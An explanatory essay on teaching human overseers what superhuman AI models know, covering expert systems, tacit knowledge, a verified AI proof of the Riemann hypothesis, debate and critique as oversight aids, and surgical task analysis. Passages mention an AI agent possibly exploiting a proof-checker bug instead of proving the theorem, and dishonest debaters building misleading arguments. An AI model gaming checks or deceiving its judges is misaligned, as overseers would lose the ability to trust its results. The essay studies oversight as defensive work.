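# Transferring Superhuman Model Knowledge to Human Overseers

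## What it means to move a model's knowledge into a person

Transferring superhuman model knowledge to human overseers means taking something that an AI model has learned and no person knows, and teaching it to the people responsible for judging, correcting or approving what the model does. AI systems have played Go moves that surprised one of the world's best players and produced proofs that mathematicians cannot yet follow. An overseer who lacks the knowledge behind such work would have difficulty judging whether it is sound. Much of the evidence on how to transfer such knowledge comes from older work in which programmers and psychologists tried to get knowledge out of human experts.

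Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a technique for making AI safe should either extract everything the model knows or "create an overseer that knows all the things the model knows". The reason, according to her essay *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, is that a model that knows more than its overseer can propose a plan that looks good but has serious consequences the overseer cannot see. Training the model to answer questions about the plan does not obviously help, because people can only train it on questions whose answers they can recognise. On other questions, the model may give the answer a person would have given, even when it has a better one.

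The gap already exists in ordinary work at AI companies. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also note that when Anthropic says its model "leads" a task, the human supervises, corrects course and approves the output, but the definition doesn't require the human to understand it. They think the volume of AI work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too hard for an expert to understand. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that results may come to depend on novel mathematics, and that researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors. An overseer who has lost touch with a codebase can ask a colleague or read the documentation, but neither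 can supply machine-unique knowledge, meaning useful knowledge that a model has and people do not.

### When the knowledge started in people

An expert system is a program that reasons from rules taken from human specialists. MYCIN, a program of the 1970s for diagnosing and treating infections, is the standard example. In *Knowledge Engineering*, MYCIN's builders reproduce the session in which a user typed in rule 200. In plain words it runs:

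*If the culture came from the blood, the organism is a gram-negative rod that grows without oxygen, and it entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides (certainty 0.9).*

The program prompted the user to rate the rule's certainty from one to ten, converted the rule into its own code, and printed it back in English for approval. A doctor could read the same rule that the computer ran.

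Knowledge engineering is the work of drawing out what specialists know and writing it in a form a program can use. The first obstacle was programming. In DENDRAL, a chemistry program that preceded MYCIN, the atomic weight of carbon was written into the code, so adding an element meant editing the code. Separating the knowledge from the program fixed that but exposed the harder problem of getting the knowledge out of the expert. MYCIN's builders worked in a loop: the expert proposed a rule, the engineer entered it and reran old cases, the two discussed any failures, and the expert tried new cases until another failure appeared. They came to regard the slowness of this loop, usually called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, as one of the key problems in building an expert system. Shaw and Gaines (1996), in *Requirements Acquisition*, quote a 1983 textbook that attributes the bottleneck to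 the distance between the two people: the engineer knows far less about the subject than the expert, and the vocabulary an expert uses with a novice is often inadequate for solving the problem.

The MYCIN team had also expected that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others. Some experts could not, because they wanted to see what number similar evidence had received elsewhere in the system before deciding whether a piece of evidence deserved 0.9 or 0.6. So even a rule this short depended partly on other rules for its meaning.

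With a superhuman model, knowledge moves the other way, from the program to the person. This is easier in some ways, because researchers can question a model at any hour, have it generate thousands of examples, and inspect its internal activity, none of which MYCIN's builders could do with a physician. It is harder in others. A person has to study and practise to learn a new rule, whereas a program has it as soon as someone saves the file. The physician who supplied MYCIN's knowledge also tested the program on new cases to judge how well it had captured that knowledge. That arrangement is awkward when the source is the model that the person is learning to check.

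### Knowledge that resists telling

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or system uses but cannot fully state. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea famous, liked the example that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot tell how. His explanation in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* is that a person attends to the whole and has only a "subsidiary" awareness of the clues that make it up, and that the clues look different once attention shifts to them. Sometimes the missing knowledge could be stated, but nobody has thought to state it. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins, a sociologist of science, recalls laboratories that tried to build a laser from journal articles. The articles were good, but nobody who relied on them alone got the laser to work. A builder working from the circuit diagram would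 put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long. Anyone who had visited a laboratory with a working laser had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues, judgements and decisions behind skilled work. Its practitioners assume that an expert asked "how do you do it?" will give the textbook answer, so they ask about one difficult case instead. They reconstruct its timeline and go back over the turning points to find out what the expert noticed, what else seemed possible, and what a beginner would have missed. Experts still leave a good deal out. Shaw and Gaines raise a more basic doubt, that "transfer" may be the wrong word for what happens in these interviews. They argue that the interviewer and the expert build a model of the expertise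 together, that much of the knowledge in it is created in the process, and that the result "may bear little resemblance" to anything in the expert's head.

Both difficulties also apply to AI models. Barnes notes that describing dog breeds in words is probably much harder than teaching someone from pictures, and that it is far less clear how instructions could help a person with protein folding, where human eyesight gives no advantage. Shaw and Gaines's doubt applies because an explanation of what a neural network has learned is something that somebody built. It could help a reader while misdescribing the network, or the reverse, so its accuracy and usefulness need separate tests.

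### Michie's programme

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, was the first to state clearly the aim of teaching people what only a machine had worked out. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reported to the US Army on a project with five goals. The first was to automate the development of concepts from examples that an expert supplies, and the second was to automate the checking of machine-generated databases. The third was to develop concepts that summarise such databases, and the fourth was to do the same for "ultra-complex" domains, where no effective human concepts exist and experts could not construct any. The fifth was to develop machine methods for teaching the new concepts to human experts, so that people could master "what was previously impenetrable".

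Michie and Hayes-Michie reached this aim by considering the bottleneck in knowledge engineering, which they described as turning an expert's know-how into "say-how". The more complex the skill, the less of it the expert can put into words. Human apprentices avoid this problem by learning from well-chosen examples, and programs could do the same, using algorithms that turn a set of classified cases into a decision tree. The resulting rules had the unplanned benefit of greatly helping users understand their own field. They reasoned that if induced rules could clarify a subject that people understood poorly, such rules might also clarify one that nobody could understand at all.

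Chess endgames were the test bed. An endgame database is a complete computed table of perfect play for positions with few pieces. The table for king and two bishops against king and knight covers about 121 million positions and gives, for each one, whether White wins and in how many moves, but it contains no concepts. It had disproved the claim in specialist books that a certain defensive set-up saved the weaker side.

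Michie and Hayes-Michie also wanted all such knowledge in rules that both computers and human brains can interpret, a requirement they call the "principle of symmetry". They warn in the report that without it, the move towards automating functions such as air-traffic control and nuclear accident warning "is seen as dangerous". They give this warning in a single sentence, with no experiment or extended argument to support it. Michie's related notion of a "human window", the range of program designs that a person can both follow and carry out mentally, suggests why the form of the rules mattered so much to him.

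Most of the actual progress was on the third goal. In one logged session, the researchers gave CIGOL, a program by Stephen Muggleton, two chess positions that were illegal because the kings stood next to each other. CIGOL first proposed a rule that was too broad, and the user rejected it. It then constructed a new relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, labelled it "p39", and prompted the user for a name. The user typed "adjacent". The user could name the machine's concept in a few seconds only because a word for it already existed. In an ultra-complex domain, by definition, humans have no such word. When the project sent thirteen grandmasters a 71-move win with queen against two bishops and asked them to describe its main features, three replied, and all three asked that their comments stay private.

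The report states the final goal but gives very little evidence that anyone could reach it, beyond the partial success of one endgame scholar, A. J. Roycroft, in learning from the two-bishops database. Michie did leave a standard for judging later attempts. In 1988 he proposed three grades of machine learning, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues recount in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner must also express what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner must teach it to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied the same data alone.

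### What only the machine knows

Nearly four decades later, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, returned to chess with the same ambition. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* studies AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess to a superhuman level, and describes the problem with two overlapping sets. H is what humans know, together with the abilities that knowledge gives them, and M is the same for the machine. Humans and the machine share M∩H, only humans have H−M, and only the machine has M−H, which the paper calls machine-unique knowledge. Its example of machine-unique knowledge is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a strong and novel idea that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

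Schut and colleagues separate three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They reasonably set aside the first, because no lesson will let a grandmaster search positions at a computer's speed. Part of the gap between a model and its overseer therefore can't be taught. For the other two sources, they define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that is useful, leaves out anything irrelevant, and can be passed from one agent to another to help it solve a task. This definition is close to Michie's standard, and it makes teachability part of what counts as a concept.

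The diagram is useful but somewhat too neat. H combines the knowledge of all humanity, and any single overseer has only a small part of it. The diagram also treats knowledge as a set of items, each in one region or another. William Clancey, an expert-systems researcher whom Shaw and Gaines quote, held that knowledge is a capacity to behave adaptively and that no list of statements can fully capture it. For example, Go players everywhere have now seen Move 37, so in one sense it has entered H, but they may not have acquired whatever led AlphaGo to play it.

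### Four results that are easy to confuse

A chess player with an unfamiliar position, two bishops against a knight, can get an answer by looking up a winning move in a database. If a second team has independently built the same database and the two agree, the player has good reason to trust the move; Michie and Hayes-Michie knew of no other way to validate such a database. The player might then read a commentary that divides the winning line into phases, as Roycroft's did, and follow the whole explanation. Even then, the player might still be unable to win from a different position next month without the computer.

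People can have good reason to trust a result without understanding why it is true. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day, while mathematicians faced millions of lines of code and no accompanying paper in ordinary language. The grounds for believing the theorem are very strong, but almost nobody has learned why it is true, as De Toffoli and Duede complain in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

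A reader can also follow a clear write-up and feel they have understood it when they have not. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, separates generating a proof from verifying it, explaining it, and having other mathematicians digest it and use it in their own work. In a human proof, readers can see where the author struggled from an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and Tao regards these signs of difficulty as one of the main ways a field passes on its tacit knowledge. Too much polish makes the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, and the text becomes "easy to read and hard to learn from".

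Only performance can tell those two readers apart, and the details of the test matter. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would have researchers explain a piece of AI-assisted work to an independent examiner, without AI help, much as in a thesis defence. That rules out leaning on the model, though the questions concern work the researchers have already had time to study. Muggleton and colleagues set a test on new material. They define the comprehensibility of a program as the average accuracy with which people classify fresh cases "after brief study and without further sight" of it. Write S for a group of people, E for a set of examples, and M(E) for the program that a machine learns from those examples. Michie's ultra-strong standard then becomes an inequality:

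C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E)

The left side is people's accuracy on new cases after studying the machine's program, and the right side is their accuracy after studying the raw examples. People can learn from the examples without the program, so a rise in scores alone could reflect what they worked out themselves. Ai et al. (2020) later took the same approach to teaching people strategies for simple games.

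The inequality leaves out time, and a test given right after brief study cannot show what a person will retain. Transfer, in the full sense, is a lasting gain in what a person can do unaided on new cases, caused by the model's knowledge. Overseers need the gain to last because they will keep reviewing the model's work after the lesson ends. They need to be able to work unaided because the model's help is least useful when the model itself is in doubt. Plenty of oversight can do without meeting this demanding standard. For example, the Lean check on the Riemann proof gives better assurance than most mathematicians' understanding would.

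## Deciding what an overseer must know and what can be checked without knowing

Teaching a person something new is slow, and most of a model's knowledge has no bearing on its overseer's decisions. Before anyone designs a lesson, someone has to work out which claims the overseer must understand and which can be checked another way. The split was unusually clean for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where someone had to read the about twenty lines stating what it proves but not the 17 million lines of proof.

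The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Some zeros, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, are easy to find and are called trivial. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part ½. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website, together with a Lean proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof has 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code. Claude had also generated a version in ordinary language, but Alpöge judged it too unreadable to post. Landymore puts the length of that version at 60,000 pages; Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000, then admitted he was joking.

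### What the checkers established

Lean users share a library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities went through four questions to certify the proof. Computers can answer three of them. The questions came from Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which appeared eight days before the release.

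One is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean processes every file without an error. Dozens of people reported that it did, and all got the same output file. Compiling takes powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at an earlier, 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

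Another is whether the code proves the intended statement or only one that looks like it. In a library this large, a familiar name might not have its usual meaning. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent programs compared that file with the theorem in Alpöge's library, and both reported an exact match.

The computer's remaining job is to confirm that every step is valid. Lean leaves this to a small program called the kernel, and a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a series of such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, although Breitner had never seen one try without being asked to. Part of the remedy was to run several checkers written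 by different people. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker proven never to accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checkers' results from the day of the release. Con-leche accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and a separate checker called nanoda took just under 28 minutes on 80. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. A step of the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs were wrong, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

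### The lines that people had to read

No program can check whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by it. Xena gives the example of a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

That mistake would do little harm, because a false statement has no proof and the error would soon be noticed. It is worse when a statement is true but weaker than people think. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, came with code for one of its corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader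 who saw only that the paper had Lean code could easily have assumed that the code proved more than it did.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* takes the Riemann statement apart clause by clause. In ordinary notation, the Mathlib version is:

If ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = ½.

Without the clause about negative even numbers, the trivial zero at −2 would be a counterexample. The clause s ≠ 1 excludes a point where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. David Loeffler left this clause out when he first announced a formal statement, and two other mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, Loeffler and Stoll write in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), their version would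 have been "trivially false". The value isn't 0, so the clause makes no difference, but it took people who knew how the function behaves near 1 to see that this needed checking.

Alpöge's release also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The release uses its own statements for these functions, and they had received less scrutiny than Mathlib's. Two of them apply only where the real part of s is strictly greater than 0. Both would be false with "greater than or equal to", because there are zeros where the real part is exactly 0.

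So an overseer using formal verification needs to understand the question but not the answer. How much work this saves depends on the question. Stating the Riemann hypothesis takes about twenty lines on top of a library that experts had already vetted, while stating the Hodge conjecture currently takes more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

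### What nobody had learned

Mathematicians accepted the proof before anyone fully understood it, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* had predicted on the day it came out. Even Alpöge wrote in his note that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

People began writing explanations at once, most of them with AI help. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten Lean proof of about 76,000 lines, with a longer edition of 300,000 lines meant for reading. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) provides a 265-page guide drafted with three AI systems. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists a 73-page account in which Jimmie Adriazola marks the steps taken on trust.

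The outline of the argument is now fairly clear. According to Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), it has three stages:

1. Arithmetic gives an upper limit on a certain sum over the primes, and the limit holds throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line.
2. Analysis shows that a zero to the right of the line Re(s) = ½ would be incompatible with that limit, so no such zero exists.
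3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each nontrivial zero on the left of the line with one on the right. Since there are none on the right, they all lie on the line.

Naskręcki locates the difficulty in the first stage, and the human accounts also stop there. Rubinstein's guide reduces the upper limit to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, gives a short derivation, but Holtz states in the abstract that the key arithmetic bound is not derived. Twelve days after the release, mathematicians could therefore read how the theorem follows from the bound, but they still had to rely on the code for the bound itself.

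### Whether certainty is enough

Mathematicians had been arguing about this since before the Riemann proof. In September 2026, twenty-five Fields Medallists, including Terence Tao, issued a declaration, which Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). More than 7,000 people signed it within a week. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, quotes its central passage, in which the signatories call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions that new ideas need to develop. Peter Scholze, another Fields Medallist, had expressed a similar view about an earlier declaration. "The goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics", he says in the IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, adding that he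 generally avoids reading AI-generated text.

De Toffoli and Duede object on philosophical grounds. They hold that a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since they can in principle follow the argument themselves. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because of the certificate has no such reason. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download Sutherland's files and repeat the check instead of trusting him. But that person still has to trust a program, and learns nothing about why the theorem holds.

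Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one of them can fully absorb. He says that if it takes a whole community to interpret an AI proof, that "is not necessarily a bug". Goedecke adds that getting the verdict early is useful because once people know that a statement is true, they can look for the reason without worrying that they are wasting their time.

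An overseer who only has to decide whether to rely on the theorem just needs to be certain that it is true, and waiting to understand the proof would only delay the decision. The signatories' complaint matters more when the decision concerns something the theorem does not state, such as whether the method would work on a neighbouring problem or what the model's new technique makes possible elsewhere. Lean cannot check either question because neither comes with a formal statement.

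### Where checking runs out

Most oversight has less clearly defined goals than mathematics. Specialists agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but nobody has a comparable definition of a maintainable codebase or a research plan worth funding. An overseer can write tests for part of what these terms mean, but has to understand the subject to know what the tests leave out.

A check also covers only the property it was designed for. Xena compiled Anthropic's Fermat proof inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete files while it ran, even if the proof was valid. The people who certified the Riemann proof had the same concern and ran their validity checks on an exported copy that contained only data. In both cases, the checkers knew to take precautions because they understood how Lean works, and they could not have learned of the risk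 from the theorem.

Other consequences take too long to appear. A drug may cause harm after ten years, and a change to a bank's lending rules may show its faults only in the next recession. The overseer has to approve or refuse well before then. Small trials and historical data help if the future resembles them. Judging whether it will again requires knowing the subject.

Some disagreements would remain even with perfect information. Nguyen and the Fields Medallists can all accept that the recent AI proofs are correct and still differ over whether producing them this way is good for mathematics. Similarly, when a model recommends a plan that helps one group but harms another, teaching the overseer what the model knows may clarify what the plan would do, but it will not settle whose interests should come first.

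### Helping a less informed judge decide

When no mechanical check exists, an overseer may still be able to judge an argument about the answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems defend opposite answers and try to expose the flaws in each other's case. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. The judge does not have to follow the whole argument, because when one debater challenges a false claim, the other must defend it with something more specific, and the dispute narrows until it reaches a point that the judge can settle directly.

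In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), human judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while two models that could read it argued for different answers and quoted from the text. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. The quotations probably mattered a good deal, because the judges could rely on those words being in the story even if they didn't trust the debaters.

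Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate in a harder setting, where the judges already had strong opinions. They recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about Covid-19 and had them assess factual claims with either two AI advisers arguing opposite sides or a single adviser. Judges who saw a debate were about 10% more accurate overall. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics who had started out wrong, so debate helped least the people who most needed correcting. Human experts had also already settled the claims, and neither experiment shows that a person can judge a dispute about something no human knows.

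There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can build a long argument out of many plausible steps, at least one of which is false. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the false step, and then has nothing specific to show the judge. To rule against the dishonest debater, the judge would need to know enough about the subject to distrust the argument as a whole.

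AI-written critiques are a simpler method, in which a model lists possible faults in a piece of work and a person checks each one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that reviewers preferred a model's critiques of AI-written code to human critiques in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. The model also reported faults that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

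A much larger critique took place the week the Riemann proof came out. Alessandro Masullo had released a rival 940-page proof, written entirely by humans. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. A number theorist who wants to know whether Masullo succeeded can now examine that step without reading the rest of the proof.

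Debate and critique can both lead a judge to the right verdict without teaching the judge anything lasting. The judge in Khan's experiment would need help again with the next story. That is acceptable for a single decision but a weakness when an overseer must make the same kind of decision every week.

### A procedure for sorting

The overseer can therefore start from the decision, list each claim that must be true for approval to be right, and consider the claims one at a time.

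1. **Can someone state the claim precisely enough for a program or a measurement to settle it?** If so, run the check with tools that the model does not control. The overseer needs to learn what the check assumes and what it leaves out.
2. **If not, would a mistake show up soon, and could someone undo it?** If so, try the proposal on a small scale, and decide in advance what result would end the trial.
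3. **If not, can a debate or critique reduce the claim to points the overseer can judge?** Before relying on this, test the overseer on similar cases where the answer is already known.
4. **Is the disagreement about values?** Then pass it to whoever has the right to make that choice, with the facts laid out as clearly as possible.
5. **Is anything left?** This is what the overseer has to learn. If there is no time to learn it, the overseer can bring in someone who already knows, narrow the proposal until the claim no longer matters, or refuse.

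Frequency matters too. A claim that debate could settle once may be worth teaching if it will come up in hundreds of later decisions.

Suppose an AI agent proposes a faster version of the code that decides which hospital staff may open which patient records. The overseer can easily measure the speed, and a program can check that the old and new code give the same answers on millions of requests, or perhaps prove that they always agree. A sandbox will show whether the code tries to contact other computers during the tests. These checks require the overseer to learn very little. But suppose the new version is faster because it stores each answer for an hour. A nurse who leaves the job at noon could then open records until one o'clock. A comparison that sends each request once, with permissions that never change, would miss this. A critic model might point it out, but a trial on one ward might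 not reveal it, since few people leave in any given week. The overseer therefore needs to understand how stored answers go out of date, which is worth teaching properly because the same problem will occur in many later changes. Whoever is responsible for patient privacy should decide how long a former employee's access may last.

A machine can check much less of a treatment recommendation. Suppose a model advises an elderly patient to stop taking a blood thinner because it has found a pattern in routine blood tests that predicts dangerous bleeding and that no doctor has described. Software can confirm that the test results belong to this patient and that the other medicines on the list are correct. Researchers can measure how well the pattern predicts bleeding in records from hospitals the model has never seen. Trying the advice on the patient would show almost nothing, because stopping the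 drug might cause a stroke years later or not at all, and either outcome would be weak evidence about the advice. Two models could debate whether this patient resembles the people in whom the pattern was found, and a doctor could follow most of that argument.

The doctor has to learn when the pattern stops being reliable, for instance whether a recent infection or a new medicine could produce the same blood results in someone who is at no special risk. Without that knowledge, the doctor can only accept the advice every time or reject it every time. The patient may fear a stroke far more than a bleed, and could reasonably keep taking the drug even if the model's prediction is right.

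## How much knowledge comes out of human experts and reaches trainees

The doctor deciding about the blood thinner has to learn something that so far exists only in a model. Researchers have far more experience with an easier case, in which one person teaches another. The expert is willing to help, speaks the trainee's language, and once learned the job in much the same way. Even so, a respected teacher can leave out more than half of a procedure without noticing.

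### Four ways of questioning an expert

In a structured interview, the interviewer works through a prepared list of questions. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, interviewed six trauma surgeons about the cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which the surgeon cuts through the front of the neck and puts a tube into the windpipe. They asked each surgeon what the operation is for, when not to do it, what equipment and steps it involves, and how to choose between alternatives at each decision. The surgeons corrected written versions of their answers, and the researchers merged the six versions into one document. This method is orderly, but the surgeons answer from memory with no patient in the room, and the interviewer can't ask about a step that nobody put on the list.

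Alternatively, the expert can talk while doing the job. An analyst then goes through the recording to work out what the expert paid attention to and in what order, a method called protocol analysis. The recording may catch details that would never have come up in an interview, but it misses whatever the expert does too quickly or automatically to mention.

*The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* compares protocol analysis and a structured interview with two exercises that are more artificial, the card sort and the laddered grid. In a card sort, the expert sorts cards labeled with object names into piles and explains the piles. In a laddered grid, the interviewer repeatedly asks for broader and narrower categories to build a hierarchy. Eight experts took part in each of two fields, which Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999) identify as flint tools and pottery in *The experimental evaluation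 of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*. Despite its popularity, protocol analysis was the least efficient of the four methods. It eventually collected a large amount of knowledge, but it took a lot of work.

The critical decision method starts from an unusual real event. In *Critical Decision Method*, the psychologist Gary Klein, who helped invent the method, dates it to a 1988 project with fire commanders for the US Army. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe it as an extension of an older procedure, which the US health agency AHRQ explains in *Critical Incident Technique*. The newer method includes protocol analysis and memory tests.

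Suppose a paediatrician once sent a feverish child to intensive care while the child's blood pressure was still normal. She suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and she was right. An interviewer might ask her these questions:

1. What happened, from the moment you walked in? The interviewer draws a timeline from her answer and reads it back for her to correct.
2. When did you stop thinking that this was an ordinary fever? It was before any test results arrived, although she doesn't remember making a decision.
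3. What were you looking at just then? The child's hands were cool, and when she pressed a fingertip, the colour was slow to return.
4. What else could have explained that? A cold room could have, but the child had been under blankets for an hour.
5. Would you have done the same if the hands had been warm? She thinks she would have waited for the blood test.
6. What would a new doctor have made of this child? A new doctor would probably have been reassured by the blood pressure.

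In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello (2026) describes how she and her colleagues used interviews about real incidents to build sepsis training at a children's hospital. One product was an inventory of the cues doctors use to judge whether blood is reaching the hands and feet.

The method depends on the expert's memory, and people who know how an incident ended may falsely remember predicting it. The fifth question asks for a guess about something that never happened. An incident also reveals only the knowledge needed to handle it, so the paediatrician's story would reveal nothing about a child whose sepsis begins with confusion. Commoncog's *An Easier Method for Extracting Tacit Knowledge* adds that the technique is very hard to learn and takes a lot of time.

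Applied cognitive task analysis is a simpler alternative for people with no background in psychology. The interviewer first asks the expert to break the job into a handful of steps and pick out the ones that need difficult judgement. The interviewer then conducts a "knowledge audit", which asks for real examples of expertise, such as a time when the expert noticed something that others missed or a time when the equipment disagreed with the expert's own judgement. Next, the expert works through a challenging simulated case, and the interviewer asks about each event in it. Finally, the interviewer puts several experts' answers into one table to show where they conflict.

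Militello and Robert Hutton published this method in 1998. They knew it was less accurate and less powerful than the critical decision method, but thought its simplicity was worth the loss. To test it, they taught it to graduate students, who interviewed fire commanders and naval electronic warfare specialists and then revised training courses in both fields. Expert instructors evaluated the revisions and approved of them. This is some evidence that the students had picked up the right material, but it doesn't show that trainees would learn more from the revised courses.

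Shadbolt and colleagues explain why few of these methods have been thoroughly tested. Reliable statistics might require more than twenty experts, who are scarce and expensive. To measure how complete an expert's account is, researchers need a fuller account to compare it with, and often none exists. Students are easier to recruit, and their teachers can supply the right answers, but students may not solve problems the way experts do. In one small experiment, giving the experts feedback changed how much knowledge they produced, but a later experiment with three times as many people found no such effect.

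### What surgeons leave out

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a University of Southern California study, measured the gaps in surgeons' teaching. The researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy and recruited three more surgeons to help list everything the operation requires. The list had 46 items: 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions.

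On average, the experts omitted 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions. A trainee might therefore hear that it is time to cut through the membrane but not how to find it by touch.

The researchers then interviewed the same three experts. On average, the experts described 44% of the items before any prompting and 66% after it. Prompting added eleven items to the average expert's account, which still omitted about fifteen. Interviewing several experts and combining their answers is one way to fill such gaps.

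An earlier study at the same university found something similar for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons as they demonstrated the procedure to junior doctors. The surgeons were told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards they could describe the procedure again and add anything they had missed. Sullivan then interviewed them in detail, and the team used the interviews to draw up one list of 26 essential steps and another of the decisions. The table shows how much of those lists each surgeon had covered while teaching.

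| | Said what to do | Said how to do it | Described the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. Even the most thorough left out more than half of the decisions, which include how hard a doctor can push the camera without causing harm. A junior doctor can't easily learn that limit by watching, because a push that stops in time looks much like one that was never going to be dangerous.

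### Why they leave it out

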